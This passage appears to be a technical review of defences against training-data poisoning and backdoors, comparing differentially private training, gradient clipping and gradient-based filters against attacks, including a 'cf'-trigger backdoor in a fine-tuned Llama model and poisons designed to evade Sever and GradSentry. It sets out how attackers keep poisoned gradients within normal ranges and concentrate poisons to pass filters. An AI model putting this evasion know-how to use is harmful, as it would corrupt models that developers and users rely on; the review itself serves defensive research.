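| Re-training on the poisoned data only | 17.81% |
| First training on clean data only | 16.67% |
| Apparently both | 8.97% |

In the third row, DP-SGD ran only before the poison arrived, so it had no poisoned gradients to clip. It still protected the model about as well as DP-SGD during re-training. To investigate why, Hong and colleagues used a toy problem with two-dimensional data. A model trained with DP-SGD was more confident about points near its decision boundary, so an attacker would have to change the parameters further to move a target across it.

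Jagielski and Oprea (2021) argue in *Does Differential Privacy Defeat Data Poisoning?* that differential privacy isn't itself a defence against poisoning, and that robust learning algorithms account for much of its success.

### Several poisons

When the attacker could add several poisons, clipping alone did not stop the attack on the linear Purchase-100 model. The attack succeeded more than 94% of the time at every clipping limit. Lowering the limit from 8.0 to 0.1 did raise the average number of poisons a successful attack needed from 1.08 to 5.43, while the model lost only about 1% of its accuracy.

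Lowering the limit by a factor of 80 made the attacker use only five times as many poisons, probably because clipping shortens clean gradients too. Once the limit is below the norm of almost every gradient in the batch, almost all the clipped gradients have the same norm, and lowering the limit further shrinks them together, much as a lower learning rate would. Clipping can remove a poison's extra length but can't make it count for less than a clean example. This fits Hong and colleagues' results, in which limits below 0.1 did not raise the number of poisons any further and began to reduce accuracy more.

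Adding noise did stop these attacks, but it greatly reduced the models' accuracy. With a noise multiplier of 0.4, attack success on the linear model fell to 7.14% and the attacker needed 27.5 poisons on average, but the model lost about 75% of its accuracy. At a multiplier of 1.0, no attack succeeded on a network with a hidden layer, but it lost 61%. Hong and colleagues attribute this loss to keeping the amount of noise constant while the gradients shrink during training. They suggest scaling the noise to the previous epoch's average gradient norm, though this would give up the privacy guarantee.

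### The attack that clipping did not stop

Hong and colleagues also tested clipping against the two indiscriminate attacks on the linear dress-and-coat classifier. Against random label flips, a clipping limit of 4.0 cut the relative accuracy drop from 0.028 to 0.011, but adding noise increased the drop again. Against the attack by Steinhardt and colleagues, limits of 4.0 and above did not help, and a limit of 2.0 raised the drop from 0.178 to 0.217.

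With clipping, the ratio of the poisons' average gradient to the clean examples' average gradient fell from 2.527 to 2.221 for the flips, but rose from 2.497 to 3.645 for the attack by Steinhardt and colleagues. Hong and colleagues conclude that clipping made the poisons' gradients smaller and reduced their influence. This doesn't follow for the attack by Steinhardt and colleagues, because the ratio rose and the accuracy did not recover.

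The ratio is a poor measure of influence because, once training has settled, it depends only on the number of poisoned examples. This is also true for clipped gradients, so the ratio should have stayed at 2.5. A value of 3.645 means that either the gradients were measured before clipping or training had not settled, and the paper doesn't specify which.

Hong and colleagues' other explanation fits the evidence better. The poisons from Steinhardt and colleagues are copies of only three images, and Hong and colleagues argue that the classifier first fits its boundary to these copies and then adjusts it slightly for the clean images. Suppose that, once the classifier has fitted the copies, the feature vectors have length 10 and the clipping limit is 4. By the formula for the last-layer gradient, a poison whose label has a probability of 0.90 has a gradient norm of 1.4, so clipping doesn't change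 it. A clean image whose label has a probability of 0.10 has a norm of 12.7, so clipping shrinks its gradient by more than two-thirds. Clipping then mostly weakens the influence of the clean images that could have corrected the model.

The accuracy figures from ordinary training support this. The classifier predicted the assigned labels of the copied poisons more often than those of the clean images, but it predicted a different label for most of the flipped images. So clipping would have shortened mostly poisoned gradients in the flip attack and mostly clean ones in the attack with copied images, unless the three copied images have unusually long feature vectors. Hong and colleagues didn't test the explanation directly, for example by replacing the copies with varied images that the model learns equally well. Removal would have been easy in the attack with copied images, since a check for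 duplicates would have left only three poisons.

### What k poisons can do to a private model

*Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* (2024) bounds each training update, whatever the poisons look like. It assumes that n examples in the batch are poisons and that each one's gradient takes the most extreme value clipping allows in every coordinate at once. This is deliberately pessimistic, because one gradient can't be extreme in every coordinate. Without clipping there would be no bound, because a single poison could have a gradient of any size.

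*Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners* (Ma, Zhu and Hsu, 2019) starts from the definition of differential privacy. A randomised training method is ε-differentially private if changing one training example multiplies the probability of any set of resulting models by at most e^ε. A smaller ε gives stronger privacy. The factor e^ε is about 1.1 for ε = 0.1, 2.7 for ε = 1 and 2,980 for ε = 8.

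Let J be the attacker's average cost, a number of at least zero that measures how far the trained model is from what the attacker wants. Changing one example can cut J to no less than e^(−ε) of its value. Changing k examples one after another gives

J(poisoned) ≥ e^(−kε) × J(clean).

An attacker therefore needs at least (ln τ) / ε poisoned examples to reduce the cost by a factor of τ. For a factor of 100, the minimum is 47 examples at ε = 0.1, 5 at ε = 1 and 1 at ε = 8.

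By the same argument, k poisons can multiply the attack success rate by at most e^(kε), and they can't reduce the failure rate below e^(−kε) times its starting value. If a clean model gives the attacker's answer 1% of the time, the stricter of these two limits caps the success rate as follows.

| Poisons | ε = 0.1 | ε = 1 | ε = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1% | 2.7% | Over 99.9% |
| 2 | 1.2% | 7.4% | Over 99.9% |
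| 5 | 1.6% | 99.3% | Over 99.9% |
| 10 | 2.7% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| 40 | 54.6% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

The guarantee is strong for the first few poisoned examples and then almost vanishes, because the exponent grows with their number, k. At ε = 1, it provides little protection beyond four poisoned examples. Limiting the attack in Souly and colleagues' experiments, which used 250 poisoned documents, to a 10% success rate would require an ε of about 0.009.

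DP-SGD gives a slightly weaker form of privacy, which allows the factor e^ε to fail with a small probability δ. Ma and colleagues show that a finite number of poisoned examples can then bring the attacker's cost to zero. In the example above, with ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001, the bound reaches zero at 13 poisoned examples.

Ma and colleagues also attacked two other private learners, based on logistic and ridge regression. The attacks worked when there were enough poisoned examples, but did less damage than the bound allowed. Either private training protects better than the bound guarantees, or stronger attacks exist.

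Certifying robustness in practice takes a lot of noise. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) covers an attacker who poisons the training data and alters the input at test time. Its experiments train an ImageNet-pretrained image classifier using DP-SGD with a clipping limit of 1, a noise multiplier of 3 and batches of 128 images. A CIFAR-10 image appears in about one step in 390. Over those steps, it shifts the sum of gradients by at most 1, while the noise in any one direction accumulates to a standard deviation of about 59.

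### A backdoor in a language model

In the most informative recent test of private training, Waheed, Duddu and Szyller (2025, *AMULET*) varied the number of poisoned examples. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B to classify film reviews by sentiment, using 67,349 training examples. They inserted the trigger "cf" at a random position in some reviews and gave those reviews the target label. They ran each setting five times, with and without DP-SGD.

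| Poisons | Success, undefended | Success, ε = 8 | Success, ε = 1 | Accuracy, ε = 8 | Accuracy, ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 17.4% | 2.4% | 1.3% | 94.4% | 90.3% |
| 67 | 98.9% | 3.6% | 2.0% | 94.2% | 90.1% |
| 673 | 99.95% | 54.7% | 50.2% | 94.1% | 89.5% |
| 3,367 | 100% | 97.3% | 98.6% | 93.8% | 88.1% |

A model trained on clean data without DP-SGD was 95.8% accurate. So at ε = 8, the defence stopped 67 poisons and lowered accuracy by about 1.5 points, but it did almost nothing against 3,367. Waheed and colleagues explain that a few dozen poisons are outliers that clipping and noise can suppress, while thousands share a gradient direction, so limiting each one doesn't restrain their combined effect. The ten aligned poisons combine in the same way on a smaller scale.

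Waheed and colleagues also say that the pattern follows the bound by Ma and colleagues. It has the same general shape, but the bound is too loose to explain the measured rates. At ε = 1 the bound allows 67 poisons to succeed almost every time, but the measured rate was 2%. At ε = 8 it barely limits even a single poison. Raising ε from 1 to 8 also changed attack success very little, although it makes the bound far weaker. This suggests that clipping caused much of the drop in attack success and that the exact amount of noise mattered less, as in Hong and colleagues' experiments. Waheed and colleagues don't report a run with clipping and no noise, which would have tested this.

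They also ran ONION, which deletes odd words instead of whole examples, on the same attack. When they applied it to both the training data and the test inputs, attack success stayed between 6.8% and 8.3% at every number of poisons, and accuracy fell by about two points. DP-SGD did better against 67 poisons, and ONION did far better against 3,367. However, "cf" is easy for ONION to detect, and it found the trigger in every triggered input. A trigger made of ordinary words could be much harder to remove, whereas DP-SGD does not depend on what the trigger looks like.

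### What each defence costs in clean data

The accuracy lost by removing examples depends mostly on how many clean ones the detector removes. In their developers' tests on CIFAR-10, AGPD and EPIC-0.1 each lowered accuracy by up to about 2.5 points, and more aggressive versions of EPIC lowered it by up to eight. Waheed and colleagues used data without poisons to measure the accuracy lost with a cruder filter, which ranks examples by an estimate of how much each one helps predictions on held-out data and deletes a fixed share.

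| Dataset | All data | 10% removed | 40% removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census income | 84.6% | 81.8% | 77.6% |
| Faces (LFW) | 81.4% | 80.8% | 78.3% |
| FashionMNIST | 83.5% | 79.2% | 75.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 83.7% | 75.4% | 70.5% |

The 1.4 to 2 points lost to private fine-tuning at ε = 8 look small next to these figures, and the 5 to 8 points lost at ε = 1 look large. Fine-tuning a strong pretrained model is the easy case for DP-SGD, and Hong and colleagues' small CIFAR-10 network lost far more.

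Removal and clipping treat rare clean examples differently. If an unusual but correctly labelled image has a gradient norm of 10, deleting it removes all of its influence, while clipping the norm to 1 leaves a tenth. But clipping shortens every hard example's gradient at every step, including those of examples that a detector would not flag for deletion.

Noise has another drawback, because the privacy guarantee applies to any small group of examples, whoever wrote them. If 67 poisoned reviews can barely change the model, 67 honest reviews in a rare dialect may barely change it either. *Differential privacy has disparate impact on model accuracy* (Bagdasaryan, Poursaeed and Shmatikov, 2019) raises this concern, and *Like Oil and Water* (2025) raises the wider concern that methods for protecting rare groups may conflict with defences against poisoning. None of the poisoning experiments above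 reports accuracy on rare groups separately, so average accuracy may understate the damage from both defences.

Clipping and removal could also work together, since a detector may leave few enough poisons for clipping to withstand. If a detector with 98% recall had filtered the 3,367 poisons in Waheed and colleagues' largest attack, about 67 would have remained. That is enough for 98.9% success against ordinary training but only 3.6% against DP-SGD at ε = 8. Neither defence alone would have stopped that attack. The estimate assumes that the poisons a detector misses are no stronger than the rest, and nobody appears to have tested the combination.

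## Can an attacker keep poisoned gradients in the normal range?

An attacker can usually keep every poison's gradient as small as those of clean examples, but may need more poisons to do so. The increase can be large in indiscriminate poisoning, where the clean data counteract the attack, but is small in targeted and backdoor attacks, where they have little effect on it. Some detectors have still worked against attackers who knew about them, but the detectors' developers ran most of those tests.

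### How many poisons a size limit requires

Suppose a defender deletes every example whose gradient norm exceeds a limit c, and an attacker wants training to end at certain parameters. Training can rest there only if all the gradients at those parameters add up to zero. Let n be the number of clean examples, G the norm of their average gradient at those parameters, and k the number of poisons. The clean gradients add up to a vector of length n × G, so the poisons' gradients must add up to a vector of the same length in the opposite direction. The sum of k vectors of length at most c can't be longer than k × c, so

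k ≥ n × G / c.

If 50,000 clean examples have an average gradient of norm 0.02, their gradients sum to a vector of length 1,000. With each poisoned gradient limited to a norm of 2, the attacker needs at least 500 poisons to cancel that sum.

The mean of the poison gradients is then 100 times as long as the mean of the clean gradients and points in the opposite direction, as Hong and colleagues expected of indiscriminate poisoning. But a single poison's gradient has norm 2, which would not stand out if many clean examples have gradients of that size.

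The minimum of 500 applies when every poison's gradient reaches the limit and points in exactly the right direction. If each gradient has a cosine similarity of s with that direction, the minimum becomes n × G / (c × s). The table gives the minimum number of poisons for 50,000 clean examples.

| Norm of the average clean gradient | Limit 2, perfect alignment | Limit 1, perfect alignment | Limit 2, cosine similarity 0.25 |
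|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 500 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| 0.002 | 50 | 100 | 200 |
| 0.0001 | 3 | 5 | 10 |

The bottom row is closest to a backdoor attack, where the average clean gradient can be close to zero. A real backdoor takes more than three poisons because the model also has to learn the trigger within a limited training time, but the limit on gradient size barely increases that number.

Filtering by gradient norm can even help the attacker. Suppose the sum of length 1,000 comes from 200 clean images that the attacker's model misclassifies, each with a gradient of norm 5 in the same direction, while the other clean gradients cancel out. If the defender trains on the poisoned data and then deletes every example with a norm above 2, the filter removes those 200 images. The remaining clean gradients sum to zero, so the clean data no longer pushes the model away from the attacker's parameters.

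### Why this is only a guide for deep networks

The loss of a linear classifier is usually convex, so any point where the gradients sum to zero minimizes the loss, and training leads there. A deep network has many points where the gradients sum to zero. Training may end at a different one from the one the attacker chose, so the minimum number of poisons doesn't guarantee success.

An attack can also succeed with fewer poisons than the formula suggests. Developers usually stop training a deep network before its parameters settle, so the gradients never have to cancel exactly. Many parameter settings may produce the behaviour the attacker wants. The formula gives the minimum number of poisons for one setting, and the attacker can look for another where the average clean gradient is smaller.

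The limit also applies to gradients computed at the attacker's chosen parameters. A defender who scores the examples at an early checkpoint, or with a model trained on trusted data, would measure different norms, and a poison that fits the final poisoned model may fit a clean model badly.

### Cancelling the clean gradients

*Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks* (Lu, Kamath and Yu, 2023) studies the same cancellation condition without a limit on gradient size. For some models the attacker still needs a minimum number of poisons, because the loss limits how much each one can contribute.

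Take logistic regression with two classes and weights w. Let t be an example's score, positive when the classifier agrees with its label. The dot product of the weights and the example's gradient is then −t / (1 + eᵗ), which is never lower than about −0.28, however long the input is. If the attacker wants a model that is confidently wrong about clean data, the clean gradients will push the weights to shrink, and the poisons have to counteract this. Each poison can contribute at most 0.28, so the attacker needs at least

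τ ≈ 3.6 × (w · average clean gradient)

poisons for every clean example. If the dot product is 0.1, that means 36 poisons for every 100 clean examples.

A poison contributes its maximum of 0.28 when t is about 1.28, where the classifier gives the poison's label a probability of about 78%. The poisons that contribute most are therefore ones the model already classifies as labelled, so a defender who looked for badly fitted examples would miss them.

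Least-squares regression has no such minimum on poisons. A single example's gradient can be as large as the attacker likes, so Lu and colleagues conclude that any share of poisons, however small, can be enough. A limit on gradient norms would matter more here because it would restore the minimum of n × G / c.

In a neural network, the last-layer gradients must cancel in the same way, so a minimum still applies. Meeting that minimum may not be enough, because the gradients of the earlier layers must cancel too.

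Lu and colleagues tested this on image classifiers. To get their target parameters, they directly overwrote a trained model's parameters to lower its accuracy. They then altered copies of clean images until the gradients nearly cancelled at those parameters, and retrained the model from scratch on the clean and altered images together. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy the models lost.

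| Data and model | Parameters overwritten directly | τ (poisons per clean image) | 3 poisons per 100 clean images | 10 per 100 | τ per clean image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits, logistic regression | 71 | 1.15 | 23 | 64 | 70 |
| MNIST digits, convolutional network | 25 | 0.98 | 10 | 20 | 24 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 22 | 1.29 | 14 | 16 | 20 |
| Tiny ImageNet, ResNet-34 | 25 | 1.08 | 13 | 16 | 23 |

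Reaching the target parameters took about as many poisons as clean images, which few attackers could supply. But on CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet, 3 poisons per 100 clean images did more than half the damage, so an attacker with far fewer poisons than it takes to reach those exact parameters can still do a lot of harm.

### Matching direction and ignoring size

*Witches' Brew* (Geiping, Fowl and colleagues, 2020) introduced gradient matching, the clean-label attack used in many tests of EPIC. The attack alters training images so that their summed gradient points the same way as the gradient of the target image with the attacker's label. In most of the paper's tests, each pixel changes by at most 8 or 16 steps out of 255.

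The attack maximises the cosine similarity of these two gradients and ignores their lengths. Geiping and colleagues chose this because gradient sizes vary so much during training that no fixed set of images could match them throughout. They also prove that every training step lowers the loss on the target with the wrong label, provided the training gradient keeps a positive cosine similarity with the target's gradient and the steps are small enough.

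Their measurements on a ResNet-18 agree with this. In a network trained on clean data, the similarity was positive in the first phase of training and then turned negative, so ordinary training began to push the network away from the attacker's label. In the poisoned network, the similarity stayed positive throughout.

An attacker who spreads the attack over many images doesn't need any of them to have a large gradient. Suppose a single copy of the target with the wrong label would have a gradient of norm 10. If 500 poisons each have a gradient of norm 0.2 and a cosine similarity of 0.1 with that gradient, together they contribute 500 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 10 in that direction. A threshold of 2 would flag the mislabelled copy but none of the 500 poisons.

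Geiping and colleagues don't report the norms of individual poisons, so these numbers are only an illustration. Hammoudeh and Lowd did plot individual norms for a different clean-label attack on images, and found the norms were a poor guide to which images were poisons.

Ignoring gradient length also made the attack stronger. When the poisons had to match the target gradient's length as well as its direction, average success on CIFAR-10 fell from 91% to 61%, though matching the length worked better on very narrow networks. Matching direction alone does worse for indiscriminate poisoning, where the lengths have to cancel. Lu and colleagues adapted gradient matching to that aim, and with 3 poisons per 100 clean images it lowered the CIFAR-10 model's accuracy by 6 points, compared with 14 for their own attack.

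The constraints do make the attack less reliable:

- **Smaller pixel changes.** With 1% poisons and changes of up to 16 steps, the attack succeeded 90% of the time on a ResNet-18. In a separate benchmark that allowed 8 steps, it succeeded 45% of the time.
- **An unknown model.** In the same benchmark, poisons made with a ResNet-18 succeeded only 8% of the time on a VGG11. Poisons made with several kinds of network raised this to 35%.
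- **More targets.** With 1% poisons, success fell from 90% for one target to 65% for two and 36% for four, because the same poisons had to match several gradients.

On ImageNet, which has over a million training images, an attack that poisoned 0.05% of them with changes of up to 8 steps succeeded 80% of the time against a ResNet-18.

### Filters and private training against gradient matching

Geiping and colleagues tested a filter that deletes outliers. They poisoned 2,000 CIFAR-10 images (4% of the dataset), and the published counts imply that all were in one class of 5,000. When the filter deleted 10% of the class, 248 of the 500 deleted images were poisons. Random deletion would have removed about 200. When the filter deleted 20%, it removed 467 poisons, compared with about 400 at random.

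This filter did not use gradient norms. Geiping and colleagues say such filters usually work on a network's features, and their plots show the poisons about as far from the class average as clean images. The poisons do differ from clean images in other ways, such as the isolation that EPIC checks for.

They also tried private training, but reducing the attack's success rate below 15% lowered accuracy by more than 20 points. They clipped the average gradient of each batch instead of each example's gradient, so the test measures the effect of noise and provides little evidence about per-example clipping. Clipping each example would probably not have stopped this attack either, since per-example clipping did poorly against hundreds of poisons in the language-model experiment. An attacker who knew the noise level and allowed for it when making the poisons did better against this defence.

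### Attacks that treat the filter as a constraint

*Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (Koh, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) considers an attacker who knows the clean data, the test data and the training procedure, and who looks for the most damaging poisoned examples that the defender's filters would accept.

They attacked linear support vector machines, with poisons equal to at most 3% of the clean data. The defender used one of five filters, each of which deleted the most unusual 5% of each class. The filters measured:

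- an input's distance from its class average
- that distance along the line between the two class averages
- the loss
- the distance to the nearest neighbours
- how far the input lay outside the data's main directions of variation.

Even against the filter that limited the damage most, the attacks raised the error from 3% to 24% on Enron spam emails, from 12% to 29% on IMDB film reviews, and from 1% to 8% on Dogfish, a set of dog and fish images. They had no appreciable effect on handwritten ones and sevens.

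The poisons avoided the filters partly by sitting close together. Koh and colleagues prove that for support vector machines and logistic regression with two classes, copies of two points, one in each class, can do anything that a more varied set of poisons could. Each copy has many near neighbours, so it looks normal to a nearest-neighbour filter. A check for exact duplicates would catch the copies, but adding small random differences between them would get around it.

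Second, the poisons fitted the poisoned model well. An earlier attack chose points with the highest possible loss, and the loss filter limited the error on the Enron emails to 10.0%. When Koh and colleagues required the poisons to have a low loss under the attack's target parameters, the error rose to 23.7%.

### What these results say about gradient norms

For a linear support vector machine, a gradient-norm filter would delete the longest inputs among those with a score below 1. The score t is positive when the classifier agrees with the label, and the hinge loss is max(0, 1 − t). If t is below 1, the gradient is the input vector, possibly with its sign reversed, so its norm is the input's length. If t is above 1, the loss and its gradient are both zero.

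The distance filter also limits an input's length, because an input within a distance r of its class average can't be longer than r plus the length of that average. This limit isn't identical to a norm filter's, so the error rates above don't carry over exactly. But the proof that two points are enough covers any filter that accepts a convex set of inputs in each class, and the inputs below a fixed length form a convex set. An attacker could therefore concentrate the poisons in the same way against a norm filter.

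The formula from the start of this section shows why 3% poison was enough on the Enron data. With 4,137 clean emails and about 124 poisons, the poisons can balance an average clean gradient, including the regularisation term, of at most 3% of the largest poison gradient norm. The attacks therefore reached parameters where the average clean gradient was small, although the model misclassified about a quarter of the test emails. Koh and colleagues deliberately searched for such parameters by looking for models with high test error and low loss on the clean training data.

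Limits on size still matter. Koh and colleagues call the distance filter essential, because without it an attacker could change the model arbitrarily. The filter on position along the line between the class averages also reduced the damage. Without it, 1% poisoned data raised the error on ones and sevens to 4%.

The attacker also has to predict which model the defender will train. When the defender switched to the logistic loss, or passed through the data only once, the attacks stayed effective against four of the filters, but the loss filter significantly reduced the damage. An example's loss depends on the trained model, so poisons that fit the model the attacker expected may fit another one badly. Gradient norms in most models also depend on the trained parameters, so an attacker who is unsure of those parameters would have to keep the norms further below the limit.

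Stronger regularisation, which penalises large weights more heavily, generally increased the error against the distance filter, even though it might seem to limit the poisons' influence. Koh and colleagues suggest that a more constrained model is less able to fit the poisons and the clean data at the same time.

### Sever against gradient cancelling

Lu and colleagues also tested their attack against Sever, which removes examples whose gradients extend furthest along the direction of greatest variance. They used MNIST and had Sever remove as many examples as the attacker had added. One version of the attack allowed any pixel values, and the other kept them within the range of the clean images. The table shows the points of accuracy lost.

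| Model | Poisons per 100 clean images | Any pixel values | Any pixel values, with Sever | Normal pixel range | Normal pixel range, with Sever |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 3 | 22.8 | 12.8 | 11.3 | 9.7 |
| Logistic regression | 10 | 63.8 | 59.8 | 26.8 | 25.5 |
| Convolutional network | 3 | 9.6 | 5.6 | 5.9 | 4.4 |
| Convolutional network | 10 | 20.1 | 16.6 | 12.5 | 11.3 |

Sever reduced the damage in every row, but only slightly when the attacker kept pixel values in the normal range. That restriction usually reduced the damage more than Sever did. In three of the four rows, the unrestricted attack did more damage with Sever than the restricted attack did without it, and in the fourth the two were nearly equal. However, a simple check for impossible pixel values would catch the unrestricted attack.

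A normal pixel range doesn't guarantee a normal gradient size. An MNIST image has 784 pixels with values between 0 and 1, so an all-white image is a vector of length 28, far longer than a real digit, which is mostly black. The test therefore shows that Sever had trouble with this attack, but not that the poisons' gradients had ordinary norms.

Sever may be weak here because the model misclassifies many clean images near the attacker's parameters. Those images then have large and varied gradients, so the direction of greatest variance need not come from the poisons. Lu and colleagues don't test this explanation. They also used only the version of Sever that removes a share of the data equal to the true share of poisons, whereas Sever's developers removed twice that share over four rounds in their regression experiment.

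### GAS against an attacker who knows about it

Hammoudeh and Lowd optimised poisons to evade GAS, the score based on cosine similarity with an attacked input's gradient, but GAS still detected them almost as well as before.

Evading GAS should be hard, because the score measures the alignment that makes a poison work. An attacker who halves the cosine similarity to hide from GAS needs either gradients twice as long or twice as many poisons. Longer gradients would be easier for a norm filter to detect, so if the defender uses both measures, the attacker's main option is to add poisons.

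Gradient matching could evade a norm filter in this way, but GAS would probably catch it because the attack aligns the poisons' gradients with the target's. However, GAS can do so only once the defender has an attacked input to compare against.

### GradSentry against diluted poisons

Zhao and colleagues designed their own adaptive attack on GradSentry, which flags examples whose gradients spread evenly over many directions. Their attacker knew how GradSentry scored examples, which layer it used and how it chose the threshold. To make the poisoned examples' gradients more like those of clean examples, the attacker added two harmless sentences to each prompt, asking for a careful and detailed answer, and kept the first 50% or 70% of the genuine answer before the malicious sentence.

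GradSentry still found every poisoned example on all four datasets, and filtering reduced the attack success rate to zero. Without the filter, the diluted attack succeeded at least 98% of the time in seven of the eight settings and 66% of the time in the eighth, WebQA with half of the answer kept.

This may not have been a hard test. The attacker kept both the trigger and the malicious sentence, which Zhao and colleagues believe dominates the gradient's structure. Keeping more of the genuine answer also makes the poisoned answer longer. If GradSentry partly detects long answers, as the earlier evidence suggests, this change would raise the poisons' scores instead of lowering them. The test doesn't cover a malicious output as short as a normal answer, which might score low without special effort by the attacker.

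Zhao and colleagues limit their claim of robustness to the attack they tested. They note that a stronger attacker could search directly for poisons with low scores, though this would be difficult because text can't be changed by tiny amounts as pixels can. They add that weakening the malicious part of the gradient wouldn't be enough, since the score largely ignores size. Yet elsewhere in the same appendix they conclude that any change that keeps the backdoor effective also keeps its detectable signature, which is too broad a claim to rest on a test with one malicious sentence.

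### How much a developer's own test is worth

A successful attack on a defence is stronger evidence than a failed one, because it reveals a weakness no matter who ran the test, while a failed attack shows only that one attempt didn't work. A defence's developers also have little reason to keep trying after an attack fails. But they know their method better than anyone else, so their tests are still useful, particularly when they describe a stronger attack they haven't tried, as Zhao and colleagues do.

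The loss filter's effectiveness depends on whether the attacker plans for it. With the same data and number of poisons, the error on Enron emails was 10.0% against an attack that ignored the filter and 23.7% against one designed with the filter in mind. Koh and colleagues also found that the older attacks they tried, which didn't account for defences, failed against the filters.

Attackers' tests of defences can be biased against the defences. Geiping and colleagues tested private training without per-example clipping, and Lu and colleagues used a fairly cautious version of Sever. Both choices may have made the defences look weaker.

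Independent tests of gradient detectors are rare. A separate paper tested Sever, but Kamath is an author of both papers, so the test isn't fully independent. Its result does count against a defence he helped develop, though. Several outside groups have tested EPIC and mostly found it less effective than its developers did, but they used existing attacks not designed to evade it. The strong results for GAS and GradSentry in adaptive tests come only from their own developers, so their resistance to a determined attacker remains uncertain.
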